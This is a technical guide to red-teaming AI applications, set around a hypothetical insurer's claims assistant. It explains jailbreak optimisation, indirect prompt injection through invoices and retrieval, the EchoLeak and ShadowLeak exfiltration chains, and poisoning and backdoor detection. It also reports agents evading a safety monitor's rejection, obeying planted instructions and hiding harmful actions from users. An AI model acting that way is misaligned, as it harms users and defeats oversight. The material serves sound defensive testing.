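In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and adjusted it until the model was likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If x is the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_H the tokens of the agreeable opening, the search minimises

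L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If each of the five tokens in an opening has a probability of 10%, the loss is about 11.5, and the model writes the whole opening once in 100,000 tries. If each probability rises to 80%, the loss falls to about 1.1, and the model writes the whole opening about a third of the time. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the attacker adds up the losses for all of them.

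Tokens are discrete word fragments, so they can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. The algorithm therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It tries a random selection of these swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. The resulting text is usually gibberish to a human reader.

The objective covers only the opening words of the answer. It relies on the fact that text which starts by agreeing seldom turns into a refusal. But the model sometimes agrees and then refuses or writes nonsense, so testers have to grade the complete answer.

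Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and sent them to commercial chatbots, where some also worked, even without access to the chatbots' weights. Filters can easily spot gibberish, so the original method now matters mainly because subtler ones grew out of it. Transfer remains a concern. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems.

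### Attacker models that learn from refusals

An attacker without access to the target model's weights can use another language model to search for prompts that work. This model receives a goal, writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. Anthropic uses an attacker model without safeguards of its own to imitate a human tester who wants help with hacking. It may call the target up to 400 times and finds out when a safeguard has blocked it. It can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point, which removes the refusal from the text the target sees. The exercises run in isolated environments where a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so testers don't have to infer success from the wording of an answer.

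Adapting an attack to the model's answers seems to make a large difference against well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Adaptive attacks caused most of the successes, while fixed methods of disguising the text hardly ever worked. An expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Testers who used only a stored list of encodings would have missed most of the successful attacks in these studies.

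The families differ in the access they need and in what they cost:

| Family | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing and role-play | A chat window | Minutes to hours of writing |
| Encoding | A chat window | Almost nothing, with free software |
| Long conversations | A chat that keeps earlier turns | More queries per attempt |
| Invented earlier turns | A programming interface that accepts a conversation history | Very little |
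| Gradient search | The weights of the target or a similar model | Hours of computing on graphics processors |
| Attacker models | Many queries and some feedback | Fees for two models, and the risk of a closed account |

OWASP notes that limiting how often each user may query the model makes any search that depends on feedback harder. A claimant can also send only a few letters. But a claimant could open an account with the same model provider, guess at the insurer's system prompt and practise attacks there first. The testers should include that rehearsal in their plan.

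### Images as prompts

A vision-language model can read text in images, so an attacker can put an instruction in a picture instead of typing it. This may work better than typing because developers may have trained refusals mostly on typed requests, and a filter that scans typed text misses words in a picture unless it extracts them first. Timm and colleagues included converting text into images among their transformations, and they recommend filters that can read such text.

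If the insurer let its assistant view claimants' photos, a tester could write an instruction on a note and place it beside the dent. To learn whether the image matters, the tester should submit the instruction in the letter, then in the photo, and finally submit a photo whose note contains a harmless sentence. If the instruction works only in the photo, the weakness lies in how the system handles images. If it also works in the letter, the tester has found an ordinary prompt injection.

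An attacker can also optimise an image that contains no readable words. The aim is the same as for a suffix, but the search changes pixels:

minimise −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | v + δ, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here v is the original image and δ the perturbation. Projected gradient descent works directly on this problem because pixel values can change in small steps. The attacker often has no need to keep the image natural-looking and can drop the limit on the size of δ. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a single optimised image could make an open vision-language model comply with many harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Testers should repeat such an experiment with the unaltered image and with random noise, because adding any image may change how often a model refuses.

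Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimised images to attack a range of open models and found that the images rarely worked on models not used in the optimisation. Written instructions are therefore a better use of a tester's time when the target's weights are secret. An attacker can optimise images directly against an open-weight model.

### How well models resisted in 2026

A universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

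Finding jailbreaks had become harder, at least for some models. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

That comparison covers only two systems, in the most heavily defended subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break, because an attacker can retrain them not to refuse and switch off any filters around them. Across the models in a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation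 in resistance, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work each company put into its defences.

Later results were similar. In May 2026, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In July, Timm and colleagues compared four leading models. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from their building blocks, and an experienced tester composed another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subjects, including chemical weapons and hacking.

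| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance and left out methods that learn from the target's answers, which worked best in the Italian study. Their automated graders also missed 23.6% of successful attacks but counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and missed the threshold. The true counts for the two weaker models are therefore probably higher, and the two stronger models may have had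 jailbreaks that scored just below the threshold.

Anthropic hired outside testers for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, which a weaker model had helped to assemble or aim.

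Anthropic does not treat these as failures of its safeguards, because its policy allows each piece and the company expects weaker models to produce something similar unaided. It reports no experiment to support that expectation. The sessions give testers a reason to judge what an attacker has by the end, as well as each answer separately. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

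Jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. It was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons.

### Effort and success rate

The success rate describes a particular set of attempts, so it does not measure how much work an attacker must do to find a prompt that works. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a stored collection, and a tester then spends seven hours inventing a prompt that works on 90% of requests. The measured success rate rises from 0% to 90% within a day, although the model has not changed. The developer can learn more about who could carry out the attack from the seven hours of work than from the success rate.

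An attack with a low success rate can still take little effort. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once about half the time.

Timm and colleagues connect the two measures by expressing effort in money. If testing one candidate attack costs $5 and 2% of candidates turn out to be universal, finding one costs about $250 on average. If none of 1,000 candidates works, the true share is probably below 0.3%, so finding one probably costs more than $1,600 on average. Their actual calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-duplicates of each other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that the amounts are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

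Effort also has weaknesses as a measure. It is usually based on one discovery per model, which is too few to calculate a confidence interval, and it depends on the tester's skill, tools and luck. The 74 hours spent on Fable 5.1 and the seven hours on the earlier system involved different people and subjects, so they don't show a tenfold improvement. The effort required can also drop suddenly, because once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can use it without repeating the week of work an expert may have spent finding it.

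People also disagree about when a jailbreak has succeeded and timing should stop. A hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Testers can avoid this dispute by defining success beforehand, including how many requests the jailbreak must work on and how useful the answers must be. Their report should also describe who did the testing.

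The insurer cannot tell from any of these results whether a letter can trigger a €3,000 payment. Providers concentrate their strongest safeguards on subjects such as biological weapons and hacking, and the UK AI Security Institute found much weaker protection on other subjects. For example, a filter trained to recognise requests for nerve agents is not designed to stop a polite letter about a bumper.

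## Testing the application around the model

An insurer can legitimately ask its assistant to look up a policy, summarise a letter or pay a claim. The model has no reason to refuse these requests, so a jailbreak test won't show what happens when the same request appears in a garage's invoice. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need direct access to the assistant.

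The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application lets the model do. A model that can only summarise an invoice containing malicious instructions may produce a bad summary, but one that can also read other customers' files and send messages may leak those files. OWASP calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim because, as Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

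In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide an LLM application into the ordinary software on the outside, the code that assembles prompts, and the model. They argue that many faults arise as data passes between these parts, so testing each part alone can miss them.

### From a planted sentence to a payment

Suppose a dishonest garage adds a sentence to a repair invoice instructing automated systems to approve the claim in full. The insurer's software extracts the invoice's text, splits it into passages called chunks, and indexes each chunk by its embedding. When a claim arrives, the software retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the claim's and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then decides what to do and may call the payment tool.

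The testers can measure each step separately. The results here are invented:

| Step | What the testers check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The index contains the sentence after an upload through the garage portal | 10 of 10 invoices |
| Retrieval | The sentence reaches the prompt when a realistic claim arrives | 80 of 200 claims |
| Decision | The model requests a payment that it does not request when the invoice lacks the sentence | 20 of those 80 |
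| Tool call | The payment software accepts the request | 5 of those 20 |

The whole attack works on 5 of 200 claims, or 2.5%. The garage could raise that rate to 6.25% with the same planted instruction, just by wording its invoice so that every claim retrieved it. A team that looked only at the ledger would miss this. A team that pasted the instruction straight into the prompt would test only the model's decision, not the upload portal or the payment software.

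Testers need good logs to reconstruct these steps. OWASP recommends recording every tool call with its arguments, along with which chunks entered each prompt, their rank, and the identity under which the system retrieved them. The log should contain hashes of the chunks (short codes computed from the text) instead of the text, because otherwise the log could leak customer data.

The model's final reply is poor evidence of whether an agent did something harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which attackers usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge ruled that its reply hid the action in roughly half of those. The reported attack success rate of 8.5% therefore leaves out about half of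 the harmful actions.

Refusal rates are also a poor measure of resistance. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, no model refused in more than 1% of runs, although about four in five attacks failed. The measured success rate also depended on the grading method. A model grader counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

### Testing what the system retrieves

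OWASP advises testers to confirm that the system retrieves a planted document before they test whether the model follows it. They upload the document through a route that an attacker could use, then submit realistic claims. They should also plant instructions in documents that match those claims poorly, since a later ranking step can promote an unexpected chunk. A document can do harm even without instructions. For example, a false price list could raise payouts if the assistant relied on it. Testers can forge the list's author and date to see whether the system gives it more weight when it appears to come from the claims department.

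Testers check permissions without involving the model. They query the index directly with the credentials of one invented customer and check whether it returns chunks from another customer's file. If it does, the system fails, even if the model would have left the contents out of its answer, because the model's behavior can vary from run to run, whereas a working filter on the customer number applies every time. These filters often fail because the permissions recorded in the original file store were not copied to the index along with the documents, or were not kept current.

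The application can also keep copies of a document after the original is deleted. To check for this, the testers put a random string in a document, confirm that a search finds it, delete the document and search again, including in any cache of recent results. They repeat the test after correcting a document and after withdrawing a user's access. The test plan should state how quickly the copy must disappear, because an index that updates overnight will fail the test five minutes after the deletion and pass it the next morning.

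Many of these faults are configuration errors, which a team that only sends hostile prompts won't find. Someone with direct access to the index might also be able to recover the text from the stored embeddings, which would be a separate privacy problem.

### OWASP's four layers for agents

For agents, OWASP divides a penetration test into four layers:

| Layer | What the testers attack | Example at the insurer |
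|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model's goals and its choice of which instructions to follow | An invoice that instructs the assistant to favour one garage |
| Tools | The checks on each call and its parameters | A €3,000 payment request without an adjuster's approval |
| Infrastructure | Credentials, gateways and logs | An attempt to delete a payment from the log, using the assistant's account |
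| Messages between agents | The sender's identity and the message's contents | A forged message that reports an adjuster's approval |

In the reasoning layer, testers try injections through every outside input. They also create stressful conditions, such as a prompt that nearly fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) or a tool that fails halfway through a task. For example, an assistant may follow its rules while the payment tool works but depart from them when the tool returns an error.

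Of the useful tests, testing the tools layer takes the least effort. The testers bypass the language model and send calls straight to the software that controls access to the payment tool. They request €3,000 without approval, then three payments of €1,000 for the same accident, then a payment on another customer's policy. If the only protection is a sentence in the system prompt, all of these calls will succeed. Code that enforces the limit usually behaves the same way each time, so testers can learn more from a few well-chosen calls than from thousands of runs through the model. But this code can't detect every fraud. A payment of €900 for an invented dent breaks no limit, so the testers still have to try to trick the assistant into making one.

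Testers should also watch what an agent does after the software blocks a call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that began after a second model had rejected an action as unsafe. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a deliberately weak configuration, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the rejection. No outsider had attacked either model, so an access check has to withstand an agent that persists on its own as well as one that an attacker has hijacked.

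Much of the testing at the infrastructure layer is conventional security work, such as looking for exposed keys. OWASP adds a check on whether the agent can suppress or change its own logs during an attack. If it can, the insurer may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

If the insurer splits the work between agents, for instance with one reading letters and another making payments, the messages between them also need testing. The payment agent may never see a hostile letter but could trust a summary that repeats the letter's instruction. OpenAI tested a related danger by letting agents find a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. A tester would also forge the sender of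 such a message, since an agent that ignores unknown senders may still obey a message that appears to come from an agent it works with.

Human approval needs testing too. OWASP suggests testing it with false urgency, confusing explanations and approval fatigue. For example, an adjuster who has approved 80 routine payments that morning may not read the next one closely.

### When other software trusts the output

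Ordinary software bugs become easier to exploit when developers trust model output. If the assistant writes database queries from the contents of a letter, a claimant with no database access could slip commands into those queries, which is a form of SQL injection. Cross-site scripting is also possible. If the adjusters' web page displays the assistant's summary without neutralising any code in it, a script copied from a claim letter could run in an adjuster's browser with the adjuster's permissions.

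Testers can replace the model with a small program that returns hostile text, to see how the surrounding software would handle the worst possible output without waiting for the model to produce it. They then attack the complete system to find out whether an outsider can get that output from the real model. Developers can prevent cross-site scripting by escaping the text, so that the browser displays code instead of running it. When a model writes entire database queries, it is safer to give its database account read-only access to one customer's records, and testers can check those permissions directly.

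A link can leak data because its web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and office documents, that a researcher discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a link in invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, and Amazon addressed a similar one in its Q assistant by no longer making links clickable.

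Model output can also do harm when it contains no code or links. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether instructions planted in documents could corrupt the compliance records a model writes. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 is an average over different kinds of attack. Four kinds succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded far more often than 11%.

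### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

In January 2025, six months after Microsoft's fix, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot that needed no click. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker could email an employee but had no account at the company and no access to Copilot. For the attack to work, the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later.

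The attack got past several defences. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email read like a normal request to a human colleague. Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents and followed its instructions, which were to put sensitive data into the address of an image in its answer and not to mention the email. A filter removed outside links, but missed one less common way of writing them. The browser then tried to load the image automatically. A security policy blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data.

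Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped this version of the attack. The first steps alone would have given the researchers a leak that depended on a click, much like the 2024 flaw. A team that tested the classifier, the link filter and the browser policy separately could easily have judged each gap minor.

Aim Security reported the attack privately to Microsoft, which began repairs that spring and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies published details on 11 June 2025. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

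The same paper describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email made the agent collect data from the user's inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not have noticed anything unusual on its own network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Testers can detect this kind of leak by planting the address of a server they own and watching for visits.

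### Leaks between users and from the system prompt

An application can show one user's data to another even without an injection attack. For example, a cache might store answers by question alone, so a second customer who asks "What is the status of my claim?" receives the first customer's answer. Testers create two accounts, put a different random string in each, and search for each string from the other account. They repeat this with both accounts active at once, after logging out, and with any feature that stores memories between conversations.

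Testers should assume that attackers can read the system prompt. According to Ifeng's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a hacker known as Pliny published the complete system prompt and tool definitions of Anthropic's coding agent just over two hours after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. The text was 953,659 characters long and covered 128 tools, compared with 31,881 characters for the prompt that Anthropic had published.

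Leaking the prompt matters most when it contains a secret, such as a password, or a rule that the system depends on people not knowing. If the insurer's prompt says that claims below €300 skip the photo check, fraudsters who see it can keep their claims under that amount. The testers should therefore try to extract the prompt and also read it themselves to work out what an attacker would gain from it.

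### Inputs built to exhaust computing resources

A language model's running cost depends on how much text it reads and writes, and an attacker may control both. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token reply costs 2 cents, but a letter that makes the model write 50,000 tokens costs $2 in output.

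Agents can multiply costs because they may reread the whole conversation at every step. Suppose each tool call adds 2,000 tokens and a hostile document keeps the agent working for 100 steps. The agent then reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, which costs about $81 before any discount for repeated text. All of this would count as one claim under a limit on requests per minute. OWASP recommends limits for each user and for all users together. Testers should also look for a cap on tokens, tool calls and time per task, and check that the software enforces it when the agent gets stuck in a loop.

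Most image classifiers do the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, so altering the pixels barely slows them down. The software that opens the file is easier to overload. A plain image measuring 30,000 by 30,000 pixels can compress to a few megabytes but occupy 2.7 gigabytes of memory when unpacked. Testers submit such a file to an isolated copy of the application and check whether the upload page rejects it before unpacking.

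Attackers can also slow down object detectors, which compare candidate boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. 100 candidates form at most 4,950 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million. In *Phantom Sponges* (2023), Shapira and colleagues computed perturbations that slow a detector by adding many false candidates, while it still detects the real objects. Accuracy tests could miss this attack, so testers should also record the time per image. A delay may be a serious problem in a car, even if it matters little to the insurer.

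### What the large agent tests found

Gray Swan has run the largest public tests of agents, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first of these two competitions, and Dziemian and colleagues on the second:

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
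| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve, because the tasks differed and the second competition usually required attackers to hide the harm as well. Attackers broke every model at least once in both competitions, and in the second their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A real garage would know much less about the insurer's system, although it could try again every month.

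Indirect attacks have generally worked better than direct ones. In the 2025 competition, they succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Both rates can exceed the 3.4% rate per attempt because a session can contain many attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. One likely reason is that a model can learn to rank the operator above the user, but still has to use a document's contents to do its job.

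Gray Swan also turned successful attacks into a benchmark, which developers now report in their system cards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition in 2026, up to August, which supply new attacks. These are the results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September:

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
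| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used nearly the same number of attacks (1,804 and 1,810), but different safeguards. In about half of the coding runs, a classifier passed Fable 5.1's work to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects that model. Scores also depend on the set of attacks. The Decoder earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, before Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

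An average across interfaces can also hide a weak one. Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 0.0% for tool use and 0.3% for coding, but 4.1% for operating a computer through a graphical interface. The gap was much wider for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a coding environment failed, while in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the insurer let its assistant click through a garage's website, a good coding score would be little evidence that the assistant was secure there.

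Fixed attacks can't adapt to the model under test. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the competition's scenarios. It found attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human testers found attacks in 13%. Resistance to GPT-Red's attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its newer models, so these figures may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker.

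Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testers who develop injections only against a cheap open model may therefore conclude too quickly that a stronger one is safe.

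## Testing for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning changes the model by tampering with its training data or parameters, so the effect stays in the weights even if someone later deletes the bad data. A patterned sticker or a planted instruction doesn't change the model and has no effect once someone removes it. Deleting a hostile document and its copies from a retrieval index also ends that attack. At the insurer, the main suspect is the dishonest garage, whose photos and invoices help train the damage grader.

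### What the attacker has to control

| Control over | What it allows | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and their labels | Pairing chosen inputs with wrong outputs | A garage uploads photos of scratches with invoices for major repairs |
| Training examples only | Teaching the model to rely on a marking in correctly labelled examples | A garage puts the same sticker on every badly damaged car before photographing it |
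| Parameters | Editing or retraining the weights directly | Someone replaces the pretrained network that the insurer downloads as a starting point |
| Code | Changing the training program or the software that loads the model | A tampered library swaps labels during training |

The second attack usually needs more examples than the first. The model can already predict the "severe" label from the damage in those photos, so it is less likely to learn to associate the sticker with that label.

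Poisoning can make a model worse overall or target a single input, such as one particular car. It can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to the training process and, later, to an input where they can place the trigger. The garage has both kinds of access, and it can place the trigger by putting a sticker on any car it repairs.

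### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In the classic example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. An attacker can do this by adding mislabelled pictures of stickered stop signs to the training data. A network poisoned this way can be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures.

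*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple equivalent in a language model. The model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, a short nonsense phrase precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before.

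An accuracy test averages results over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. Even if 1 in 10,000 test photos showed the garage's sticker, a backdoor that worked every time would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Benchmark scores sometimes help reveal a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell when the backdoor switched off refusals and rose when it made the model speak negatively. A tester needs a clean model for this comparison, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

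### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, received about 10 or 40 tokens per weight.

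For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

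The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, as one earlier study assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

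Smaller experiments with other backdoors also found that success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added by fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool.

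These models are modest and the behaviours simple. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a model many times larger or for a more complicated backdoor. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later training that teaches a model to refuse. Backdoors did survive safety training in earlier experiments with "sleeper agents", but the researchers had inserted them by fine-tuning.

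The result is nevertheless a good reason to distrust limits set as percentages. If the insurer lets no garage supply more than 1% of its training photos, one garage could still supply 1,000 photos in a set of 100,000. The figure of 250 comes from language models, so the testers have to measure how many photos it takes to poison the damage grader.

### Reconstructing a trigger in a vision model

If the testers have a finished classifier and no access to its training data, they can search for a trigger directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known method. For each label t, it looks for the smallest patch that sends every image to that label:

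minimise over m and Δ: Σₓ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·Σ|m|

Here f is the classifier, Δ is a pattern, and the mask m sets how much of the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The first term is the loss for label t on a set of clean images x. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly. Gradient descent can solve this.

In a clean model, the patch usually has to cover much of the image before the model gives every stop sign, yield sign and speed limit sign the same label. In a backdoored model, a patch about the size of the real trigger may be enough. The testers look for a label whose mask is unusually small. Each mask's score is its distance from the median mask size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. Testers usually flag a small mask if its score is above 2.

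Suppose a classifier with seven labels gives masks of 310, 280, 350, 300, 330, 290 and 40 pixels. The median is 300 and the median distance from it is 20. The smallest mask scores 260/(1.4826 × 20), or about 8.8, so its label is very suspicious.

The insurer's grader has only three labels, too few for this calculation. With masks of 2,200, 2,100 and 1,700 pixels, the 1,700-pixel mask would score 2.7 and raise an alarm, although it is only a fifth smaller than the median. A better test would be to train several graders on trusted data and compare their mask sizes for "severe".

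The method also assumes a small trigger that works on every image, so it can miss a faint pattern spread over the whole photo, or a sticker that changes the grade for only one make of car. Before relying on a clean result, testers should run the search on a model they have backdoored themselves, to check that it can find a backdoor with their settings.

### Scanning language models

The same search is much harder in language models. Tokens can't change gradually, the trigger may be several tokens long, and there is no short list of outputs to check one by one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get around this by making the model reveal candidates. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

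1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It extracts character strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The output becomes less random and differs sharply from the normal answer. The model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, also treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
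4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It detected 83% of the 12 Llama models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

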